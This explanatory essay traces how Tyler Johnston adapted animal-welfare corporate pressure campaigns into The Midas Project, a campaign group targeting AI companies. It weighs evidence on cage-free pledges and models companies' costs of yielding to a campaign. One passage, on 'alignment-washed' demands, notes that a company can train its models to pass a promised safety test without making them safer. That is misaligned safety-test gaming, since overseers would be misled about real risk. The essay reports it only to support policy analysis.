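# Tyler Johnston's case for adapting corporate campaign tactics to AI companies

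## How corporate campaigns work and why Johnston turned to AI

Tyler Johnston argues that the campaigns animal welfare groups used to change food companies' buying policies can also make AI companies adopt safety commitments. These campaigns work through credible threats. Once a company believes, from what happened to others, that refusing will bring a damaging campaign, it can be better off agreeing.

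Johnston learned the method at The Humane League, an animal welfare group best known for pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It was Johnston's first job after a degree in English literature. As a student, Johnston had spent a summer as an intern at the Good Food Institute, researching investment in alternative proteins. Johnston later founded The Midas Project, which has put similar pressure on AI developers since 2024.

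A corporate campaign is an organised effort to make a named company (the target) adopt a specific policy (the demand, which campaigners often call an "ask"). Campaigners first approach the company privately and, if that fails, apply public pressure. Johnston explained how The Humane League runs these campaigns in *Tyler Johnston on helping farmed animals, consciousness, and being conventionally good*, an interview that freelance writer Amber Dawn posted on 10 March 2023. The two had met in Prague during a residency programme that ran from September to November 2022, so Johnston's figures and opinions probably date from that autumn.

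### The stages of a campaign

A campaign begins with a choice of whom to persuade. The Humane League started out as Hugs for Puppies, holding demonstrations against fur, and then spent some years handing out leaflets and recipes, hoping to turn people vegan. Most vegans said they had changed their own diets after hearing the arguments, so it seemed reasonable to expect the same of others. The group later moved to companies. Johnston said it is much easier to change the minds of a dozen executives than those of ten million consumers.

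Research on leaflets gives the move some support. Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal programme of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described one experiment in Wiblin and Bollard (2021), *Lewis Bollard on big wins against factory farming and how they happened*. Josh Tasoff and colleagues gave half the people at a leafleting table material about factory farming and the other half something unrelated, then tracked what they bought for two years. They found no statistically significant fall in meat consumption. This is only one study, and it doesn't test whether executives are easier to persuade, but it suggests that The Humane League lost little by giving up leaflets.

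Next, staff contact a company privately, tell its managers that a welfare reform is possible, show them evidence that customers want it, and make the ethical case against battery cages, the small wire enclosures in which egg farms have traditionally kept hens. Johnston worked on this outreach. Managers asked detailed questions, such as what it would take to install one housing system instead of another, or whether The Humane League's standard did more for the birds than the National Chicken Council's weaker one. The person who decides may be a regional supply manager rather than the chief executive. Chief sustainability officers were often allies, since companies hire them to push for improvement. Johnston had also heard of a fast-food executive who cried on a call after learning how the company's birds lived. In Johnston's experience, a surprising number of companies did not oppose reform.

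If extended outreach fails, the campaign goes public. Supporters demonstrate, post on social media and write opinion pieces for local newspapers until the bad publicity hurts the company more than the reform would. Johnston thought this tended to work because most of the public already agreed with the campaigners. By Johnston's figure, 94% of consumers find battery cages unacceptable once they learn how little space the birds have. The Humane League now cites a lower figure, 85% of US adults, in a press release published as Ohlemeier (2026), *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*.

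Disapproval on that scale does not mean shoppers will act on it. *Tactics In Practice*, a March 2026 evidence review by the research group Faunalytics, cites a US study in which 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. Few customers call a company to demand a kinder policy either, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026). Campaigners therefore have to turn widespread but passive opinion into publicity that executives notice.

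When the target concedes, the campaigners end their campaign against it and take the result to its competitors. Johnston summed up their message as "look what happened to your competitor". A company that believes the threat can avoid a campaign by agreeing at once, so a fight with one company can produce pledges from hundreds. This approach depends on a reputation for persistence. Johnston said executives could easily dismiss the campaigners if they expected them to lose interest.

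Brulliard (2016) reported in *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* that nearly 200 US companies had made cage-free pledges in the two years to August 2016, promising to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated date, usually 2025. These companies included every major grocery and fast-food chain, and together they bought half the eggs laid in the country.

A more recent case followed much the same course. Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Stop & Shop, Food Lion and other US supermarket chains, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025, but at the end of 2024 it moved the date to 2032, citing bird flu, weak customer demand and high egg prices. Over the following year, Vox reported, animal welfare groups protested at its headquarters outside Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its shops are. In March 2026 the company agreed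 to two-year benchmarks, annual progress reports and signs in its egg aisles, but it kept the 2032 date, seven years after its original deadline. Target then published a detailed cage-free plan, which The Humane League presented as part of the same momentum. The order of events fits Johnston's account, though Target may have had other reasons.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Johnston's main evidence that the method works was the growth in the cage-free share of US laying hens. That share rose only from 3% to 5% in the years before 2015, but it had reached 36% by the time of the interview and has since risen to about 48%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated in its report of 1 July 2026 that the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens, and USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts all hens laying eggs for the table at 312 million on the same date. Iowa Egg Council's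 *Egg Industry Statistics* also gives a share of about 48% for May.

Companies appeared to be keeping nearly all their cage-free egg pledges until the big 2025 deadline. In August 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported that companies around the world had met 92% of the pledges due by 2024. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025. Faunalytics found that by February 2026, companies had met only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025. That figure includes the earlier pledges, which companies had mostly kept, so the rate for the 2025 pledges alone must be lower.

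These percentages also count companies, not hens, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a supermarket giant. This matters because supermarkets sell more than half of US eggs and are the buyers furthest behind. Costco and Trader Joe's have largely kept their promises, while Vox lists Kroger, Publix and Walmart as far from their goals. In 2021 Bollard noted that the pledges had no interim milestones, so a retailer only 10% to 20% of the way there could still truthfully say it had broken no promise. The benchmarks that campaigners won from Ahold Delhaize look like a fix for this problem.

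Food manufacturers have a mixed record. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's have completed the change, according to The Humane League's September 2026 review, while Ohlemeier reports that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed the 2025 deadline and removed their policies. On its petition page, *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, The Humane League accuses six more brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their commitments. Both lists come from a group that is campaigning against the companies on them, but it is easy to check whether a policy is still on a company's website.

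Companies have done far worse on the Better Chicken Commitment, a harder promise that sets standards for chickens raised for meat. It has five parts, including more space, humane slaughter and slower-growing breeds, while a cage-free pledge has one. Faunalytics found that companies had met 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and that 76% of those companies had not publicly reported any progress. In Britain, the main obstacle is the slower-growing breeds, because they cost producers more. Campaigners evidently got companies to sign the commitment but could not then get them to carry it out.

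The campaigns' share of the rise in cage-free hens is harder to determine because laws were changing at the same time. The Humane League counts eleven US states that restrict battery cages, ten of which ban their use within the state. The European Union banned them from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" cages. A Vox article, whose writer had once worked on one of the state laws, credits the US change to both the campaigns and the laws. Johnston's remark that "people attribute this to corporate campaigns" does not mention the laws.

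The best attempt to separate the two is Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*. Samara Mendez and Jacob Peacock assembled data on 44 countries over 13 years and estimated the effect of pledges on the share of hens outside cages, allowing for cage-free laws and outbreaks of bird flu. Each additional pledge in a country raised that share by 0.035 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06. For the 16 pledges that Canadian food businesses made in 2017, this comes to 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens. They also tested whether housing might influence pledges instead, and reported "moderate confidence" in their result. They disclose that they planned the study while at The Humane League's own research arm.

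This effect is real but modest. Applied directly to the roughly 200 US pledges of 2016, it would explain about seven percentage points of a rise of more than forty. That probably understates the pledges' effect, because an average over 44 countries is a poor guide to the US, where the companies involved bought half of all eggs. Still, the estimate is a reason not to credit the campaigns with the whole increase.

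The evidence that campaigns produce the pledges themselves is stronger, though less formal. Faunalytics describes a 2018 review by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that found many large companies announced pledges straight after a campaign against them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners. Companies made few if any pledges in periods without campaigns. Nobody has built a database of which companies campaigners approached, when and how, so the evidence remains a collection of cases. But it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the timing as well.

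### From hens to AI

In the interview, Johnston had no plans to apply corporate campaign tactics to AI. Johnston took the risk seriously, and said that a grantmaker with the same values would probably put more money into AI and other long-term risks than into any other cause. But most of the effort on AI risk was going into research, a few authors were already publicizing the arguments, and Johnston was not sure that a public outreach campaign would be useful: "I don't know if we're ready for that." Barring a radical change of values, Johnston expected to stay in animal welfare.

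By August 2023 Johnston had left The Humane League to explore AI campaigns. On 17 August Jamie Harris, who had researched the history of several social movements, published *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris 2023), a post making the general case for AI safety groups to learn from campaigns like those for hens. Johnston commented within hours that Harris was "spot-on" about the gap, and mentioned having recently left the job "to explore this very thing". The comment does not explain the change of mind, but it refers to Google's alarm over Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and the voluntary commitments AI companies had made with the White House, two developments of 2023 that would have made AI look much readier for public pressure than it had in Prague.

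Harris started from the animal welfare record. Advocates had won about 3,000 corporate policies in ten years, by Bollard's count, and 88% of the companies that had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2022 had done it. (This was well before the 2025 deadline.) Harris then turned to other movements:

- Anti-abortion activists in the US seem to have disrupted the supply of abortion services, and may have reduced abortion rates.
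- Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections.
- Pressure campaigns probably hastened the entry of Starbucks and other chains into Fair Trade certification.
- Prison riots and strikes seem to have led to new procedures and rules for prisoners.

Harris warned that each case came with many caveats, and some cases are more useful than others. Only the Fair Trade example closely resembles a cage-free campaign, in which a company adopts a policy and continues trading. The abortion and lethal injection cases involve cutting off a supply, and the prison case doesn't involve selling anything to the public. In all of them, determined outsiders changed how an institution behaved. This is encouraging, but it does not come close to showing that an AI company would sign and keep a safety policy.

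The more original part of the post describes what AI safety lacked. Animal welfare has "good cop" groups such as Compassion in World Farming, which work closely with industry, and "bad cop" groups such as The Humane League, which are willing to use pressure. AI safety had expert bodies, such as the research organisation GovAI, and a few protest groups, such as PauseAI, which wanted to halt the training of powerful models. Between them, Harris saw no organisation with permanent staff that kept up pressure on particular companies and was prepared to be confrontational when friendly meetings failed. The protest groups were tiny. One petition had 38 signatures, compared with nearly 375,000 for a petition by The Humane League's British branch. Harris suggested that AI safety, which had money but few campaigners, could pay to borrow some from animal welfare, which had many campaigners but little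 money.

Harris also hoped for a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. Johnston observed that the AI groups made a radical demand, a complete stop to large training runs, but that their protests were milder than many of The Humane League's. Another commenter, Ben Stevenson, who had taken part in both animal and AI protests, thought harsher tactics would not help while companies and governments were saying they intended to regulate. Harris answered that people often fail to act on their intentions, and that a few "bad cops" might hold companies to theirs. The history of the cage-free pledges supports Harris's point.

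Greg Colbourn, who had started the petition with 38 signatures, objected that the comparison was flawed. He argued that hens need someone to speak for them, whereas an AI disaster would kill the executives along with everyone else, so campaigners should appeal to the executives' wish to survive and needn't make a moral case. Harris agreed that this might make some demands easier to sell. But it would do little to persuade executives who think the danger is small, and they are the ones pressure campaigns are meant for.

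Johnston was not at all sure that any campaign could hurt an AI company enough to make it slow down in a race worth so much money. Cage-free eggs, by comparison, cost a food company only a little more for one ingredient.

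## When would an AI company give in?

Johnston went ahead in spite of this doubt. In June 2024 Johnston announced The Midas Project on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, with an argument that has five premises:

1. AI companies are in an arms race that makes all of them, even the most careful, move fast and cut corners.
2. The public thinks the risks are serious and wants the industry to slow down, but people have no easy way to express this through what they buy.
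3. Regulation is the best remedy, but it is coming too slowly, and nobody knows yet which safeguards will be most useful.
4. A campaign can connect the public's existing worry to a named company, as campaigners did with battery cages and the eggs at a local fast-food chain.
5. Companies will then compete for the public's trust by adopting better safety measures, in a race to the top.

### Do the premises hold?

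Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies are racing. Johnston's example was Google's alarm over the Bing chatbot when Google had over 90% of the web search market. A more recent sign comes from Action Network's petition *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, whose organisers want investors to boycott Anthropic's share offering. They complain that Anthropic is preparing to go public while its chief executive calls for slower AI development. The petitioners see this as hypocrisy, but Johnston's premise also predicts it, since a company in an arms race can't safely slow down alone.

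Regulation has been slow too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, lists a stalled AI bill in Britain, delays and cuts to the EU's AI Act, and a US federal policy of removing barriers for the industry. There are exceptions, such as South Korea, which has adopted strict rules. The other half of the premise, that nobody knows which safeguards will work best, is awkward for Johnston because campaigners, like regulators, have to name a safeguard.

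The polls mostly support Johnston on public concern. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of the voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast, and the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is higher. The trend is less clear, since the founder's post cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Answers like these probably depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them.

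People can express this worry as consumers more than Johnston supposed. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limit their AI use. However, their main reasons were privacy and security, and using every chatbot a little less gives no particular company a reason to change its safety policy. Johnston complained that consumers had no "Schelling point", an obvious choice people can converge on without coordinating. The QuitGPT boycott has since offered one by asking people to give up ChatGPT, but its organisers object to political donations to Donald Trump, not to OpenAI's safety record.

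It is harder to know whether people will do more than answer a survey. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls the distance between concern and action a "mobilization gap" in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the group's March 2026 trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14, the lowest score. The scale is probably relative, since the top score is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now and that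 hurt others they feel responsible for. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) gives a different account of what seems to be the same research. It reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. Both accounts may be right about the data, but the inference is doubtful, because the harms that worry people most are often not the ones that move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The two studies differ on jobs, but both rank extinction last.

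The safety policies that Johnston wants deal largely with severe risks, which are the least likely to get people to act. This is a problem for the premise that a campaign can connect public concern to a company. Unlike those risks, the suffering of a hen in a battery cage is happening now and is easy to picture. Campaigners may have to start with a more immediate harm and show that the same company is careless about both that harm and the severe risks.

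Turnout so far has been small. PauseAI UK says about 300 people joined its march past OpenAI's London office in February 2026, which it calls the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. In the same period, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. A corporate campaign can work with far fewer people than a mass movement if executives believe their customers agree with the protesters, so it is encouraging that a quarter of a sample signed a petition. But signing a petition at the end of a survey takes little effort, and it is hard to get people to do more. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages on about 3,500 UK adults. Only one changed what people did, raising clicks through to a petition or a tool for contacting an MP by two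 percentage points.

The race to the top is the least secure premise. In *UK Compass*, a June 2026 survey, 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. If so few people trust such guidelines, a company may not earn much trust by publishing its own. The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a recording of a post from the month after Johnston's, argues more broadly that the pressure to make a profit is increasingly making companies' internal safety rules ineffective.

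One case is encouraging. After a public outcry over data centres, Anthropic pledged to cover the extra energy costs they create, and most of the big technology companies then signed up too, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. This looks much like the race Johnston hopes for, although the White House was pressing the companies at the same time. It also concerned electricity bills, which people see every month, whereas they get no regular report on how well a company tests its models.

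### The cost of holding out and the cost of agreeing

Even if every premise holds, a company may still prefer to put up with the campaign. Johnston had set out a rule for this in August 2023, in a comment on Harris's post. A company gives in when

*expected cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ expected cost of meeting the demand*

The left-hand side covers anything that could reduce future income, including bad publicity, unhappy staff, strained relations with business partners and new regulation. Johnston called the rule an oversimplification. Executives sometimes act out of conscience, cage-free eggs are good for marketing, and a company may worry that giving in will make campaigners see it as an easy target. Still, he thought a calculation like this explained most of why some companies gave in and others did not, though he warned that this was speculation from experience, not analysis.

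For a food company, the cost of switching to cage-free eggs is small and, more importantly, limited. Johnston saw no such limit in AI. If the technology is worth as much as the companies believe, falling slightly behind could cost a company almost any amount, and a campaign would have to threaten a "ridiculous amount of financial risk" to win meaningful safeguards.

Harris answered that campaigners could use the race to pressure companies. If a few months' lead is worth a fortune, then anything that might slow a company by a few months is a powerful threat. In a later reply, Johnston was "much less certain" that no campaign could be costly enough, and said it now seemed obvious that competition makes companies lose more by adopting safeguards but also lose more from bad publicity and other setbacks.

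Suppose a food company spends $20 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 20% more. Meeting a campaign's demand to switch would then cost it $4 million a year. Its managers see a 30% chance that the campaign will lose them a catering contract that brings in $20 million a year. They give in because the expected loss of $6 million a year is more than the cost of switching.

Now suppose each week of lead over its rivals is worth $50 million to an AI company. A campaign would cost it $10 million in lost business. It would also carry a one-in-five chance that enough staff would leave to set the next model back by a week, which brings the expected cost to $20 million. The company would agree to publish a safety policy, which would take $5 million of staff time and testing, but it would refuse to delay the model by ten weeks, which would cost $500 million.

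| Company and demand (all figures invented) | Expected cost of withstanding | Expected cost of the demand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food company: buy cage-free eggs | $6 million | $4 million | Gives in |
| AI company: publish a safety policy | $20 million | $5 million | Gives in |
| AI company: delay a model by ten weeks | $20 million | $500 million | Refuses |

Suppose next that the race intensifies and a week's lead becomes worth $500 million. Withstanding the campaign now costs $110 million, more than five times as much as before, so Harris is right that the threat has grown. But the cost of the ten-week delay has also risen, to $5 billion, so the company still refuses.

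Let *v* be the value of a week's lead, *c* the ordinary cost of the campaign, *d* the number of weeks the company expects the campaign to slow it down, and *t* the number of weeks campaigners want it to wait. The company gives in when *c* + *dv* ≥ *tv*. As *v* grows, *c* matters less, so campaigners who want a delay must threaten to slow the company by about as long as they are asking it to wait. A campaign that could hold up an essential data centre for three months would win the ten-week delay at either value of a week's lead, and one that slows the company by a few days would lose at either value, so the intensity of the race does not decide the outcome.

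This model leaves out competition between companies. A delay hurts a company less if its rivals delay too. Campaigners can promise to target those rivals next, but the first company to agree has no guarantee that the later campaigns will succeed. Even a short delay may hurt a company disproportionately if the first to release a product takes most of the market.

The safety policy is an easy win in the table only because it never slows the company down. Suppose it commits the company to holding back any model that fails a safety test, and managers see a 5% chance of a ten-week delay. At $50 million a week, this adds $25 million to the expected cost of the demand. The total is then $30 million, more than the $20 million the company stands to lose from the campaign, so it refuses. How readily a company signs a safety policy may therefore depend on how likely the policy is to constrain it. Johnston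 argued in a footnote that if meaningful safeguards cost little, friendly discussion should be enough to get them. Pressure is useful when a demand costs more than a company would accept out of goodwill but less than a campaign can make it lose.

### What do AI companies fear?

The rule doesn't cover where the pressure on a company should come from. When Johnston announced The Midas Project, one commenter doubted that bad publicity would trouble AI companies much. The commenter thought they were probably more afraid of regulation and of losing staff to competitors, so Johnston should aim at employees, policymakers and investors more than at the public. The commenter also believed that animal campaigns had worked only on companies that sell to consumers. If so, a company like The Midas Project's first target, which sells coding software to other businesses, would be very hard to influence.

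Johnston agreed with much of this but not with the last part. Animal groups had done best with foodservice companies, which run canteens for institutions such as hospitals and universities. These companies have a few large customers, and a single university contract can be worth millions of dollars. The university cares about hens partly because its students do, so the supplier is only "one degree removed" from public opinion. The commenter replied that the hospital or university was then the real target. Johnston disagreed, saying the target is the company that campaigners name and that can end the campaign by meeting the demand. Johnston added that the tracking site Chicken Watch listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the commenter accepted the correction.

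I would not have conceded so quickly.

Johnston acknowledged that some of the manufacturers on the list sell to shoppers under their own brands. Johnston cited Perdue Farms as a clear case of a company that sells to businesses, but it also sells chicken under its own name in supermarkets. The list also includes promises, some of which food companies have not kept. The foodservice example is stronger, but students eat the eggs their canteen buys, whereas few bank customers know or care which coding agent the bank's programmers use.

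Some evidence from technology companies now shows that reputation can hurt companies that never sell to the public. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the Swiss government has repeatedly refused contracts to the data analysis company Palantir, and attributes the refusals to Palantir's "toxic reputation". The French company Capgemini dropped a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency after pressure from French officials. In these cases, though, the pressure came from governments, and the issues were war and deportation.

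Staff have had some success as well. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) credits their resistance with making Google back out. But Google was giving up one contract, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its place in a race. Managers can also overrule their staff. OpenAI employees wanted to warn the authorities about a user who later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but their bosses decided against it. This became public anyway, and a lawsuit followed.

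The commenter's distinction between bad publicity and regulation is hard to maintain in practice. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including children, the outrage led to investigations and bans in several countries, and the company then restricted image creation to paying subscribers. xAI may well have feared regulators more than bad press, but press coverage helped to bring the regulators in. Johnston's rule already includes the effects on staff, business partners and regulation in the harm a campaign can do to a company, so he and the commenter disagree more about where campaigners should aim first than about the rule itself.

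Harris also suggested how to choose a target. Research on the anti-abortion movement indicated that boycotting everything a company sells may disrupt supply more than boycotting one type of product from every company. A campaign over a chatbot might therefore hurt Microsoft, which sells many products, more easily than a specialist like OpenAI.

Campaigners also need enough money to keep going. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have had far less funding than the rest of the AI safety field. Johnston expected larger targets to require more resources, and so planned to begin with a small company, much as animal groups got local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's. But the companies training the most powerful models are among the largest in the world, and Johnston admitted that campaigners had less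 time to work up to them than animal groups had in their campaigns for hens.

### Nuclear power, GM crops and fossil fuels

Johnston's boldest claim was that public advocacy can defeat even a very strong profit motive. Johnston wrote in 2024 that advocacy had played a major role in preventing the widespread adoption of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops in the twentieth century, despite huge financial incentives to develop them. But in 2023 Johnston had written that years of bad publicity had failed to slow the fossil fuel industry significantly, because selling more oil often brings in far more than the publicity costs.

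The claim about GM crops is too strong. Farmers in the US, Brazil and Argentina grow them on a large scale, and more than 90% of American maize and soya is GM. Opponents won mainly in Europe, where governments restricted planting and British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. The supermarkets are a good precedent for a corporate campaign, but they could switch to conventional ingredients at a modest and predictable cost. Their decision was therefore much more like switching to cage-free eggs than delaying an AI model.

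Opponents of nuclear power imposed very large costs through lawsuits, licensing disputes and changes in government policy. It is hard to say how much of the industry's decline they caused, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, budget overruns, and cheap coal and gas also hurt it. France, meanwhile, built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity.

Nuclear power and GM crops both had ready substitutes, and governments could refuse permission for them. Oil was much harder to replace. AI falls somewhere in between. Customers can easily switch from one AI company to another, which makes a single company easier to punish, but they will also leave a company that has fallen behind because it waited. Johnston thought the protests against nuclear power and GM crops had gone further than was good for society, but defended campaigning on AI because he considered it uniquely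 dangerous. The comparison is therefore evidence that advocacy can be powerful, even in a bad cause.

The fight over data centres is AI's closest parallel to the fight over nuclear plants. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the US in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Losses on this scale might exceed the cost of even a long delay to a model. But the residents are objecting to noise, water use and electricity bills, and they would keep objecting even if the company published an excellent safety policy. A company gives in to a corporate campaign to make the campaign stop, and The Midas Project has no power to stop the residents' opposition.

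## What to demand and how to respond to partial progress

Campaigners have to tell a company exactly what they want it to do before it can agree. This was simple in the egg campaigns, but in August 2023 Johnston found that hardly anyone had worked out the details of the broad ideas that looked promising for AI. Johnston gave the example of outside audits in a comment on Harris's post on 18 August. A company can't commit to audits until somebody decides what they consist of, who conducts them and which models they cover, and the policy specialists Johnston had talked to were still working on this.

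### Precise and vague demands

Campaigners who ask too early are likely to get a vague promise. Johnston wrote that food businesses will readily say they are "committed to animal welfare" and will strive to give their animals happy, healthy lives. They are much less willing to promise to meet the cage-free guidelines of United Egg Producers, an American trade body, because a concrete promise exposes them to liability if they break it. Johnston worried that AI companies were mostly making vague promises, and he counted the commitments they had recently made with the White House among them.

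The cage-free pledges, which lacked milestones, showed that naming a standard isn't enough. A demand on an AI company would also need to specify timing, such as whether the company must finish testing a model before releasing it.

Precise demands can also be easier to game. In the same discussion, Ben Stevenson warned against "alignment-washed" demands, which companies could satisfy on paper without achieving their purpose. For example, a company that has promised to run a particular test can train its models to pass it without making them safer. But Stevenson thought campaigners should be slow to dismiss promises about present-day harms as alignment-washing, since they would need the people who care about those harms as allies.

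### Committing to a standard before it exists

Johnston took his solution to the missing detail from chicken welfare campaigns. Animal groups wanted companies to use slower-growing breeds but did not know which breeds were best. They therefore got companies to commit at once to using, by 2024, whatever breeds the certifier Global Animal Partnership approved after research at the University of Guelph in Canada.

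For AI, Johnston imagined a trusted nonprofit or government committee, with few conflicts of interest, that would approve methods of evaluating models. A company could then promise to put all its future models through approved evaluations and publish the results. Harris asked whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Apollo Research, which were developing evaluations, already filled this role. Johnston answered on 5 September that they were more like Cooks Venture, a company that bred slower-growing chickens. A food business doesn't want to be tied to one breeder forever, and activists have to worry that the breeder's standards will drop. Cooks Venture went out of business later that year, so a pledge that named it would soon have become impossible to keep. Johnston admitted not knowing AI safety well enough to be sure how useful a certifier would be.

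The idea suits AI in one way, because a certifier could replace outdated tests. Models improve so quickly that a test named in a 2023 pledge would probably be too easy by now. But the chicken breeds are a discouraging precedent, since they are part of the Better Chicken Commitment, which few companies have kept. A company that signs before the standard exists doesn't know how much it will cost to comply. By the time it finds out, the campaigners have announced a victory and moved on to its competitors, and they may have to campaign against the first company again.

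AI still seems to lack such a certifier in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself, and auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Neither arrangement has a trusted outsider approve everyone else's tests for severe risks.

Johnston and Harris agreed that missing detail was a risk for campaigners to look out for, but only Johnston thought it made campaigns much less promising. If researchers came up with detailed and robust policies, as Johnston expected, campaigns could demand them; otherwise, campaigns would be worth less. Johnston compared this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before people know what controls it needs. Johnston asked why Harris was more confident, but Harris did not reply in the thread. Harris's view seems right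 for a company that has published nothing, since almost any policy would be an improvement. It is less convincing once most companies have published something and the argument is about its quality.

By June 2024 The Midas Project had a simpler solution, which was to ask its first target, the coding company Cognition, for an "industry-standard" safety policy based on evaluations, so the details would come from the leading companies' own policies. Harris had also suggested starting with companies that lagged behind on safety, partly because this would ease the pressure on the leaders to race. But a campaign that makes this demand can't ask for more than the leaders already do, and in early 2025 Johnston complained that their policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

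### Looking better and being better

A well-chosen demand can still have bad effects if campaigners punish the wrong behaviour. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a short post probably from late October 2023, Johnston warned that it is easy to push companies to look better without being better. Johnston likened this to specification gaming, in which an AI system earns the reward its designers set without doing what they wanted.

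Johnston's example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a company tests its models as they become more powerful and promises stronger safeguards if the tests reveal certain dangers. The campaign's advertisements attacked the policies by quoting AI leaders on the risk of catastrophe. Johnston did not name the organisers, but his description fits Control AI, a group formed that month before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Control AI hired a truck that circled Parliament Square showing a video of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The truck had the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" on its back.

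Johnston understood the temptation to quote AI leaders on extinction, since most people would be astonished to learn what AI researchers believe. But Johnston wanted leaders to speak openly about extinction and companies to publish safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigns use these statements and policies against the companies, leaders may stop talking and companies may stop publishing. The public may also direct its anger at the more candid companies and overlook the others.

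Johnston described dealings between campaigners and companies as a repeated game, in which each side's response affects what the other does next. He argued that campaigners who want companies to be safer in the coming years should cooperate when a company behaves more safely and "defect" only when it doesn't. When the fast-food chain Popeyes promised better welfare for the chickens it buys, the animal group Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. Johnston doubted that whoever wrote the press release thought one promise had absolved Popeyes, and he assumed that its supply chain probably still involved abuse. The praise was a signal to Popeyes and its competitors that campaigners would reward companies that led on welfare and punish those that didn't.

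Suppose we change the invented figures in the earlier cost comparison, so that a campaign costs a company with no safety policy $10 million and a company with a weak one $15 million, because the policy gives campaigners something to attack. A company would then lose $5 million by publishing a weak policy, even if the policy itself were free. If campaigners criticised the weak policy more gently, so that the campaign cost the company only $4 million, publishing would save it $6 million. Campaigners could still criticise the company, as long as they did more damage to rivals that had published nothing.

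Mercy For Animals commended Popeyes when the company had only made a promise. Campaigners who give all their praise when a company signs a pledge have little left to offer for follow-through, so it would be safer to save some until the company publishes its first results.

### The case for attacking the policies

The people who attacked responsible scaling policies did not regard them as partial progress. In the Guardian's *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (21 October 2023), Connor Leahy, an AI company founder and one of the people behind Control AI, said the policies let politicians go home and claim they had done something, when "the actual policy is nothing". According to Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the policies would let companies build ever more powerful models without limits, even though the companies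 put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–25%.

Three days after the Guardian article, Leahy and Alfour (2023) argued in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that weak policies do active harm. They believed that all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped. They accused many people in AI safety of privately agreeing while publicly promoting responsible scaling, which allowed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to present a halt as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Joe Collman made the point more mildly in a comment quoted in *AI 35 responsible scaling policies*. He wanted everyone with influence over policy to know that many experts consider a halt the ideal solution, because governments are much less likely to choose an option they have never heard anyone recommend.

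One reader made a similar argument to Johnston, saying that if the leaders of AI companies think there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade or two, the public ought to know and could fairly ask why they are building the technology at all. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but said these advertisements were also meant to punish a particular company for releasing a policy. The reader replied that, in the campaigners' view, the companies were already defecting by building systems they knew might kill everyone, so there was no cooperation to reward. The reader was explaining this view and personally agreed more with Johnston.

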